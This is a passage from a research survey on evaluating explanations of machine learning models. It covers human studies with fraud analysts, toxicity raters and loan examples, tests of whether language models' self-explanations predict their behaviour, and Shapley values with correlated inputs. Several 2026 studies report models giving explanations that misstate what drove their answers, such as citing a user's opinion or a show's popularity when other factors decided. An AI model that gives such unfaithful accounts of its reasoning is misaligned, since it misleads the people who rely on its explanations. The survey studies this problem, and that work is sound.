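The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), showed the analysts the details of 200 payments, then 200 others with the model's score as well. In the last stage, the analysts also saw an explanation of the score from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. They reviewed 300 payments with each method. Every explanation listed six inputs, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

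Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with several changes. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments for each condition, and let analysts refer a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

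Their main measure was money. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the retailer more than blocking a good one, and large payments matter more than small ones. With the costs they chose, the share of revenue lost to wrong decisions is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of good payments blocked} + 3 \times \text{value of frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all good payments}}$$

The 4 in the denominator represents the payment itself plus three times its value in future business from the customer. Blocking a good payment of $100 therefore costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

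| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: frauds caught | 2021: seconds | 2024: accuracy | 2024: frauds caught | 2024: seconds | 2024: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
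| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| The same with random inputs | – | – | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| The same with irrelevant facts | – | – | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate but saved no money, and explanations didn't help. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds compared with the score alone. Part of that slowdown comes from counting each referral to a senior colleague as ten minutes.

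Neither Amarasinghe and colleagues nor Jesus and colleagues found clear evidence that explanations improved the analysts' decisions, so the two studies disagree less about explanations than the later one claims. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different and attribute the difference to their more realistic design. They credit the earlier study with a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

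Jesus and colleagues concluded that analysts were most accurate with the payment details alone, but this result depends on half of the payments being fraudulent. If the analysts had made errors at the same rates with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score and 78 to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then come first, because they led analysts to block fewer good payments, and most real payments are good. Analysts might behave differently when fraud is rarer, however. Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

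The second study is the better guide to this retailer, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. With 500 payments and 15% fraud, each condition had only about 75 frauds. The drop in frauds caught, from 49% with the score alone to around 39% with explanations, amounts to seven or eight payments and could be chance. The conditions also ran in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, when the analysts might have learned to ignore explanations.

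Analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone, although their decisions were no better. Fake explanations didn't increase their confidence in this way. The analysts could evidently tell that the time of purchase in seconds was a useless reason, but they made no better decisions with real explanations than with fake ones. In interviews, they asked for more context, such as how the highlighted inputs had related to past decisions, and for a screen that used the explanations to direct them to the details worth reading.

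Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a similar result for matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. In a simplified version of the task, participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made worse matches than people who saw only the model's scores, though most believed the highlights were helpful. People did better with highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile. These highlights showed people the evidence they needed for the decision, rather than explaining the model.

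### Comments that a model misjudged

Explanations improve decisions only if people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they reject its correct outputs. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) chose comments from Wikipedia discussion pages so that a model would misclassify half of them, which gave people many mistakes to overturn. Each of the 480 participants judged 48 comments, estimating whether a small minority, a minority, a majority or a large majority of readers would call the comment toxic. The researchers determined the right answers by asking 54 other people to rate each comment. By those ratings, the model was right only 38% of the time.

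People working alone were right 54% of the time, so they had good reason to be wary of the model. Yet the answers of people who saw its predictions matched the model's 53.5% of the time, compared with 43% for people who hadn't seen them. Highlighting the words behind each prediction barely changed accuracy, which was 52.5% without highlights and 52.4% with them, but it cut the average time per comment from 11.9 to 10.0 seconds.

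Highlights could also change which mistakes people made. Among people who saw no predictions, those with highlights missed more toxic comments (35% instead of 28%) but wrongly labelled fewer harmless ones as toxic (13% instead of 18%). The model highlights little or nothing in a comment it classifies as harmless, and people seem to have taken the lack of red as a sign that the comment was harmless. Highlights made no clear difference to either kind of mistake among people who also saw the predictions. Still, highlighting only the words the model treats as toxic can draw moderators' attention away from toxic content it fails to detect.

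Highlights also don't show what is wrong with the marked words. *BiasX* (2023) tested written explanations specific to content moderation with over 450 participants and found that they helped people detect subtly toxic posts, which readers might otherwise miss.

### Asking a chatbot about the model

If explanations are hard to use, letting people ask questions about them might help. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with 42 people who predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time of day. The study's model adds up a separate curve for each input, and everyone saw the curves. The researchers deliberately trained it on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. One group could ask a chatbot about the curves, while the other had a written list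 of questions and answers on the same topics.

Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned how far off they and the model had been. They then made predictions for new cases without feedback or help. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong. In the second set, they picked the range of an input, such as a band of wind speeds, in which the model differed most from one trained on all the data.

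| | Chatbot | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Questions right about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions right about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% (guessing) |

With either kind of help, people predicted rentals better than the model did, but they identified only about a third of its weak spots. Measuring only their predictions might have overstated how well they understood the model's errors, since they could have improved on its predictions just by knowing that fewer people cycle in high winds. The practice cases and feedback may explain the rest of the improvement, and since everyone saw the curves, the experiment can't show whether the curves helped.

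The chatbot gave no clear advantage on any of the three measures. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a larger sample to change this much, but with about 21 people per group they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They describe the results as preliminary and plan a full study that includes a group without assistance. Participants also made little use of the help they had. The chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* did help people, but it had the narrower job of pointing out what a chart leaves out.

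### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because they don't save people any work. Accepting an AI's answer takes no effort, so people will often accept it if checking the explanation is as much work as doing the task from scratch. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier.

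Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and, in a further analysis, improved accuracy. Following a line across such a maze is much quicker than solving it. When the researchers wrote the same route out in words ("left, up, right"), which was harder to check, over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted line and no lower than with no explanation.

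Two further results support the idea that people weigh effort against reward. Over-reliance fell when each correct maze earned 50 cents instead of one. It disappeared among 15 people whose explanations turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. That group was small, and the blue line made the error obvious, which a real system could do only if it could detect its own errors. Still, the result shows that people readily reject an output once they can see that it is wrong.

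These results don't contradict the theorem by Chen, Feng and colleagues about catching a model's errors, because an ideal reasoner could solve the maze without the highlighted route and would gain nothing from it. The route helps people because it saves them from searching for a solution, and because they know that a path can't go through a wall.

A highlighted route is a complete argument for the answer, and people can check each step against the maze. Most explanations of predictions don't allow this. The attributions for the refused loan applicant, −10 for income and −20 for card usage, don let a loan officer check whether the person would have repaid. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from explanations such as SHAP whether a prediction is correct, and that their own explanations were perfect, unlike real ones.

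Attributions could still make some checks quicker. Suppose the applicant's card usage was really 8% and someone typed 80. Seeing the −20, the officer could check that figure against the card statement and find the error. With the correct usage, the score would be 20 + 20 − 3.2 = 36.8, and the lender would approve. The attribution helps here because the officer has a document to compare the input with. It can't help much when every input is correct but the model has given one of them too much weight, unless the officer already knows the right weight.

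### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Researchers often use forward simulation as a substitute for the task they care about, which is making good decisions with a model's help. Buçinca and colleagues call such a substitute a proxy task. They ran their meal experiment in two versions to test whether the proxy task gives the same results as the real one. In the decision version, described above, people judged the plates with the AI's advice. In the proxy version, another 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide.

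In the proxy version, people correctly predicted what the AI would do 64% of the time, whether it explained itself with photographs or ingredient lists, so this result alone gave no reason to choose between them. But when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they answered correctly more often with photographs than with ingredient lists, by 15 percentage points. In the proxy version, 62% would have preferred to work with the AI that showed photographs, while in the decision version 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they caught fewer of its errors.

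Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI from it, but they can make a decision while barely glancing at the explanation. In a follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the photographs, as people in the proxy version had.

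This result comes from one task with two kinds of explanation, so it shows that the two tests can disagree but not how often. The apartment experiments add stronger evidence because the same people did both tasks with the same model. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model, yet they followed it no more closely when it was right. They were also worse than people with a hidden model at correcting its price for the apartment with three bathrooms. They could work out from the formula that the model would predict $1.5 million, but to see that this was too high, they had to think about who would want three bathrooms and one bedroom.

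## Explanations written by language models, and language models as test readers

Researchers use counterfactual simulation to test whether a language model's self-explanations describe what it does, as Hase and Bansal did for LIME and Anchors. The model answers a question and explains its answer. A reader sees the question, answer and explanation, and predicts how the model will answer some related questions. The researchers then put those questions to the model and count how many predictions were right. The reader can be a person or a simulator, a program (usually another language model) that takes the person's place.

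### Monkeys, turtles and bacon sandwiches

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It answered yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible and its facts were correct, but a reader who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would give the same answer about pork belly. GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

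Their main measure is called precision. For a question *x* with explanation *e*, let *C\** be the related questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\bigr]$$

where *h* is the reader's prediction and *o* is the model's actual answer. Suppose a reader can infer an answer to eight of ten related questions, and the model answers six of those eight as expected. Precision is then 75%, and the other two questions don't count.

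People disagree about which questions an explanation should help them answer as the model would. Asked whether a monkey would outlive a human being on average, a model answered no, because monkeys live for about 20 years and people for about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer the model's answer to the related question "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the explanation showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation didn't mention how long turtles or sharks live.

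Chen, Zhong and colleagues tried to settle such cases by asking whether the explanation logically implies an answer. Annotators had to follow the explanation wherever it applied and could fill gaps with common knowledge. Even so, the three people who judged each question agreed only moderately. The rule also means that a model can score lower on precision because it gets a fact wrong. If it really compares lifespans but uses the wrong figure for sharks, a reader who understood its method may still predict a different answer.

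The experiments covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require several facts, people made the predictions, and precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84% for GPT-4. On a second task, choosing the better of two replies to an online post, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people, and precision was 85 to 93%. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after its answer made no clear difference.

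These figures don't show that the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. A reader who knows only that GPT-4 answered yes about the sandwich might well guess yes about many similar questions. In a useful control, the researchers made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. What people read clearly affected their predictions, though some of the drop may come from seeing the other answer rather than from the reasons given for it.

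Other participants rated how plausible each explanation was. Their ratings barely correlated with precision (0.01 to 0.02), although raters agreed with one another much more (0.38 to 0.39). Chen, Zhong and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the models easier to predict. The near-zero correlation probably understates the link, because precision on StrategyQA was estimated from only about six usable questions per explanation.

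### What people gained

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a January 2026 study by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Its 28 volunteers, students who mostly used language models often, predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions based on StrategyQA. They saw only its original answer at first, then its explanation as well, and had to choose yes or no every time.

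With explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. A difference that small could easily be chance, and practice could also have contributed, since the explanations came second. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The follow-up questions came from seven different procedures, and the choice of procedure affected people's accuracy more than the explanations did. Without explanations, people got 82% right when the procedure only changed a word, such as "all" to "some". They got 36% right when it changed a condition, for example by asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. An explanation of the original answer often doesn't address the new condition, and explanations raised accuracy on these questions only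 to 40%.

Participants also wrote their reasoning. They did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would answer that police work is dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

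Two simulators took the same kind of test, and their accuracy rose far more with explanations than the human participants' did. The gain was about 31 percentage points for gpt-3.5-turbo and about 15 for the stronger gpt-4.1. But the simulators could decline to guess, and the scoring counted this as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, gpt-3.5-turbo answered 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. Across all the conditions, accuracy on answered questions rose by less than 3 points on average. Most of the simulator's improvement therefore came from answering more questions, and the closest parallel among the human participants is their rise in confidence.

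### Reasons, reasoning and highlighted sentences

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compares self-explanations with the older methods on the same test. Three small open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions and no human participants.

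To compare attributions with self-explanations, the researchers put the attributions into words, for example by stating that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence of the passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, from the model with the smallest gain to the one with the largest.

| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
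| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words gave the simulator too little information, and smoother wording didn't help. The large advantage of reasoning written before the answer is more surprising, because neither the 2023 study nor the January study found one. A likely cause is that both questions in a pair concern the same passage, so the reasoning about one can contain the answer to the other. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the simulator first guessed 1890. The model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine.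 Given this reasoning, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

Hong and Roth tested for this by giving the simulator one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models by 18 points on average, compared with 20 points for those models' own reasoning. Nearly all of the gain came from information about the passage that helps predict any model that reads it. Such reasoning can be useful to a reader without revealing much about the model that wrote it.

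### A favourable result and an unfavourable one

In the largest favourable study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Most of the cases were short records, much like a loan application. For example, the model might read nine facts about a patient and decide whether the patient had heart disease. The second record in each pair differed from the first in at most two facts. Five simulators predicted the model's decision on the second record, with and without the model's explanation of its decision on the first.

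Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in a simulator's accuracy that explanations achieve. If they raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

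Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5 to 15% of cases, again depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. One such case was a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

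Some of the remaining error doesn't come from the explanations, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness shouldn't treat a single run as decisive. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two models many times. Always predicting the most likely answer would have given an NSG of 78% for one model and 91% for the other. With the explanations, the NSG was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

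In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reached a much less favourable result. They used a program that looks for odd behaviour in a model's replies to real user prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the program renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the code didn't produce.

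The researchers then asked two other models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain the odd behaviours that the program had found in them. Five simulators, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted whether particular edits would change the behaviour. The explanations didn't improve the simulators' predictions.

Next, the researchers trained each model on more than 20,000 explanations from the program's own investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the models confidently named specific causes after training and were often wrong. The strong simulators also had more accuracy to lose, because they could already predict well from the conversation alone.

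In another of their tests, the models judged whether someone in an online post had behaved badly, after the user had volunteered an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. It had learned to cite the opinion whether or not the opinion had changed its verdict. The larger model was somewhat better at distinguishing the two kinds of case, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of them respectively.

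Karvonen and colleagues suggest, convincingly, that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. In a short record with two possible decisions, an explanation that names a few of the facts will probably be relevant to the next record too. The August study selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and the causes were often things that a model's explanation would be unlikely to mention. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. The model chose the show in 30 of 30 replies when it was first in the list, but in only 4 when it was last.

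The favourable study also found large differences between tasks, with an average NSG of 43% for diabetes records and only 6% for moral dilemmas. Weaker models are less likely to account for the disagreement, because both studies tested Qwen 3 models, and even the smallest in the favourable study, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote explanations that helped. The two results can both be right, since self-explanations seem to help with ordinary decisions about tidy records and to fail on surprising behaviour, where people would most want an explanation.

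The studies also disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 NSG points higher, and the replacements kept roughly 90% of the benefit. Karvonen and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict how one of the two would react to edited prompts. The model predicting itself did no better than the other model.

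### Whether a simulator can replace people

Of these 2026 results, only the 2-point gain in January comes from human readers. The gains on short records, the advantage of reasoning written before the answer and the harm done by trained explanations all come from simulators. Cost is the obvious reason, since the study by Mayne and colleagues alone required more than a million predictions.

Few studies have compared simulators directly with people, and their results conflict. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with one another was 0.50. On the task with online replies, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27, so GPT-4 again agreed with people about as much as they agreed with one another, but both levels were low. In the January study, the simulator and the participants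 made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A simulator might still be good enough to choose which explanations are worth testing with people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* and called it SimEvals. Their simulator is an ordinary machine learning model rather than a language model. It receives exactly what a participant would see, such as a person's record and its SHAP values, and learns from examples to give the right answer. The researchers then compare how accurate it is on new cases when it is given different explanations.

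They tried this on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used the human results from Hase and Bansal. The second was to predict whether the model's output would rise if a certain input rose. The third was to judge, from many records at once, whether the model's training data had contained a particular fault, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages. For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 people per group. For the first two tasks, the table gives the simulator's accuracy after 16 training examples, which is close to the number people had. For the third, it gives the simulator's accuracy with 1,000 records per question.

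| Task | Explanation | Simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 89% | 76% |
| | None | 82% | 71% |
| Say whether the output would rise | LIME | 95% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 53% | 41% |
| | Curves for each input (GAM) | 54% | 46% |
| | None | 56% | 49% |
| Detect the data fault | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | Curves for each input (GAM) | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
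| | None (predictions only) | 67% | 41% |

The explanations that worked best for the simulator also worked best for people, but the simulator's accuracy was a poor predictor of people's accuracy. On the second task, people given SHAP values did slightly worse than guessing. They may have misread the signs of the values, as people in the credit-limit interviews did. The first comparison is the weakest, because the human figures combine forward and counterfactual tests and their margins of error overlap.

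Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend SimEvals to screen explanations before a study with people, and the results support that use. If a program trained on many examples can't find the answer in an explanation, people will probably need their own knowledge to answer correctly. But people may still miss an answer that the program finds. With SHAP on the third task, for instance, the program was always right and people were wrong a third of the time.

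### Simulators that don't need the explanation

Unlike a SimEvals program, which learns only from its examples, a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge, so it may be able to predict the other model's outputs without using the explanation. In September 2026, Poché and colleagues showed how well language models can do this. Besides the test with disguised class names described earlier, they ran one with the real names visible. Four language models had to predict the labels a classifier would give to short texts, such as the profession of the person in a biography.

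With no explanations and no examples of the classifier's outputs, only a description of the task and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true label would score only 50%. If a simulator matches the classifier on every text it got right and on a share *q* of those it got wrong, then

$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.5\,q$$

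and a score of 70% requires *q* to be 0.4. So these simulators reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Presumably the same ambiguous texts misled both.

Adding explanations changed the simulators' predictions little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Both methods scored 71.2% on average. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where common sense was less useful. Telling the simulators explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

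Poché and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. Their simulators were also fairly small and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. The experiments covered explanations of classifiers, not self-explanations, but simulators can take the same shortcut in tests of self-explanations. A simulator that has to predict GPT-4's answer about turtles and sharks can simply answer the question itself. People can do this too, though two language models trained on similar text probably share more knowledge and more mistakes than a person and a model do.

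Tests with simulators need the same basic controls as tests with people. One is a round of predictions without explanations, which all three of the larger 2026 studies included. Poché and colleagues also recommend using more of the cases that the model gets wrong and, when class names are hidden, including an empty explanation that gives them away. Three further controls help to show where a simulator's gain comes from:

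- **Another model's explanation.** If an explanation by a different model helps just as much, the benefit comes from information about the task.
- **An altered explanation.** Researchers can swap in an explanation that belongs to a different case or defends the opposite answer. If the simulator's accuracy doesn't fall, it wasn't relying on the content.
- **Several simulators, with separate results.** In the August study, trained explanations helped or harmed depending on the simulator's strength, and an average could have hidden both effects.

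Researchers should also either make simulators answer every question or report separately how often they decline. Even with these controls, a simulator's gain is evidence about people only if people have taken the same test and gained too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement on January's 61%, a study would need roughly 1,500 independent human predictions with explanations and as many without, about twice what January's study collected.

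## What happens when a model has many correlated inputs

Two inputs are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together across cases. In the loan example so far, income and card usage have been unrelated. Real credit models can use hundreds of inputs, and many of these measure nearly the same thing.

Suppose the lender replaces card usage with three inputs: usage this month, average usage over the past three months, and peak usage in those months. For most applicants the three numbers are almost equal, so the lender gives each a third of the old weight:

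$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - \tfrac{0.4}{3} \times (\text{current} + \text{average} + \text{peak})$$

The refused applicant is at 80 on all three usage inputs and still scores 8, and other people's scores barely change. The average applicant is at about 30 on each, which is 50 lower, so each usage input now gets an attribution of −0.4/3 × 50, or about −6.7. Together the three account for −20, as before, but income, which still gets −10, is now the top reason for the refusal. If the lender had used ten such inputs, each would get −2.

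Basu and Maji (2020), in *Multicollinearity Correction and Combined Feature Effect in Shapley Values*, measured this effect in five kinds of model that predicted house prices from 331 inputs. When they added a near-copy of one input and retrained the models, the original input's Shapley value for one house shrank by about half in every model. In a random forest, it went from −211 to −108, and the copy's value was −102. The values shrank less for two real inputs, first-floor area and basement area, which have a correlation of 0.82. The value for first-floor area was 29 to 36% smaller than in models trained without the inputs closely related to it.

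Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, describes a different outcome, in which only one of two correlated inputs gets a high SHAP score. Both outcomes can happen because some training procedures spread the weight over correlated inputs, while others put it all on one.

### Two ways to leave an input out

With only two inputs, the formula for the Shapley value of input 1 reduces to

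$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* is again the expected output given only the inputs in *S*. To calculate it, a program has to fill in the unknown inputs somehow. There are two main ways to do it:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

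The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs with values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are. The observational version uses values only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. Both versions give each of the three usage inputs above about −6.7, so neither returns card usage to the top of the ranking.

They differ when a model uses one input and ignores another that is correlated with it. Suppose the lender goes back to the original formula, but its files also contain a copy of card usage from a second credit bureau. The formula ignores this copy, which always equals card usage. Income is unrelated to both and gets −10 either way, so we can leave it unknown. The expected scores for the refused applicant are as follows.

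| Known inputs | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38 | 38 |
| Card usage | 18 | 18 |
| The copy | 38 | 18 |
| Both | 18 | 18 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. If we know that the copy is 80, we also know that card usage is 80, and the observational version uses this. The interventional version still gives the applicant an average person's card usage. The interventional values are therefore

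$$\phi_{\text{usage}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 38) + \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 38) = -20 \qquad \phi_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(38 - 38) + \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 18) = 0$$

and the observational values are

$$\phi_{\text{usage}} = \phi_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 38) + \tfrac{1}{2}(18 - 18) = -10$$

With the observational version, income, card usage and an input that the lender never looks at all tie at −10.

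### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for the interventional version. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and ask how the output would change if someone set an input by hand. Changing the copy would not affect the output, so the copy should get zero, regardless of how the two inputs are related in the real world.

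The unused input can get −10 because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the guarantee that a player who contributes nothing gets a Shapley value of zero applies to *v*, not to the model. The copy does contribute to *v*, which falls from 38 to 18 when the copy alone becomes known. For the same reason, the uniqueness theorem that Lundberg and Lee cite for SHAP doesn't determine which *v* to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally but approximated it interventionally because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wanted to stop others from "improving" the approximation.

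Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) proposed one such improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They argue that *v(S)* should be the best guess at the output given only the inputs in *S*, taking into account what those inputs imply about the others. The interventional version can also combine one person's peak usage of 20 with another's average usage of 80, though no real applicant could have both. The training data contains no such cases, so a complex model's outputs for them may be meaningless, but the explanation still uses those outputs.

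Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring correlation can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the observational values, so the warning won't persuade anyone who prefers the interventional ones. The objection about impossible cases is stronger, at least for complex models. But calculating the observational values requires estimating how every group of inputs depends on every other, and this is seldom known.

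In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) recommend interventional values for explaining a particular model, such as a bank's, and observational values for learning about the world from data.

For the bank case, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans and ranked each applicant's inputs by each kind of Shapley value. They then set up to ten inputs to the population average, one after another, from the top of the ranking. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting an input to its average changes the output by exactly its interventional Shapley value. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one input while the others stay the same, which is doubtful when inputs are correlated.

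For the other case, they took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model with Lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the others. The observational values identified more of the 40 genes than the interventional values did, because they gave credit to relevant genes that Lasso had dropped. But interventional values did about as well when the model was trained with Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated inputs. This approach took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

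Credit for unused inputs can also be useful to a regulator. In another example by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, a model predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got observational credit although the model didn't use it. A lender's model might likewise depend on a protected characteristic through its correlates after the lender has removed the characteristic itself, and observational values could reveal this. (So could a simple check of the correlations.)

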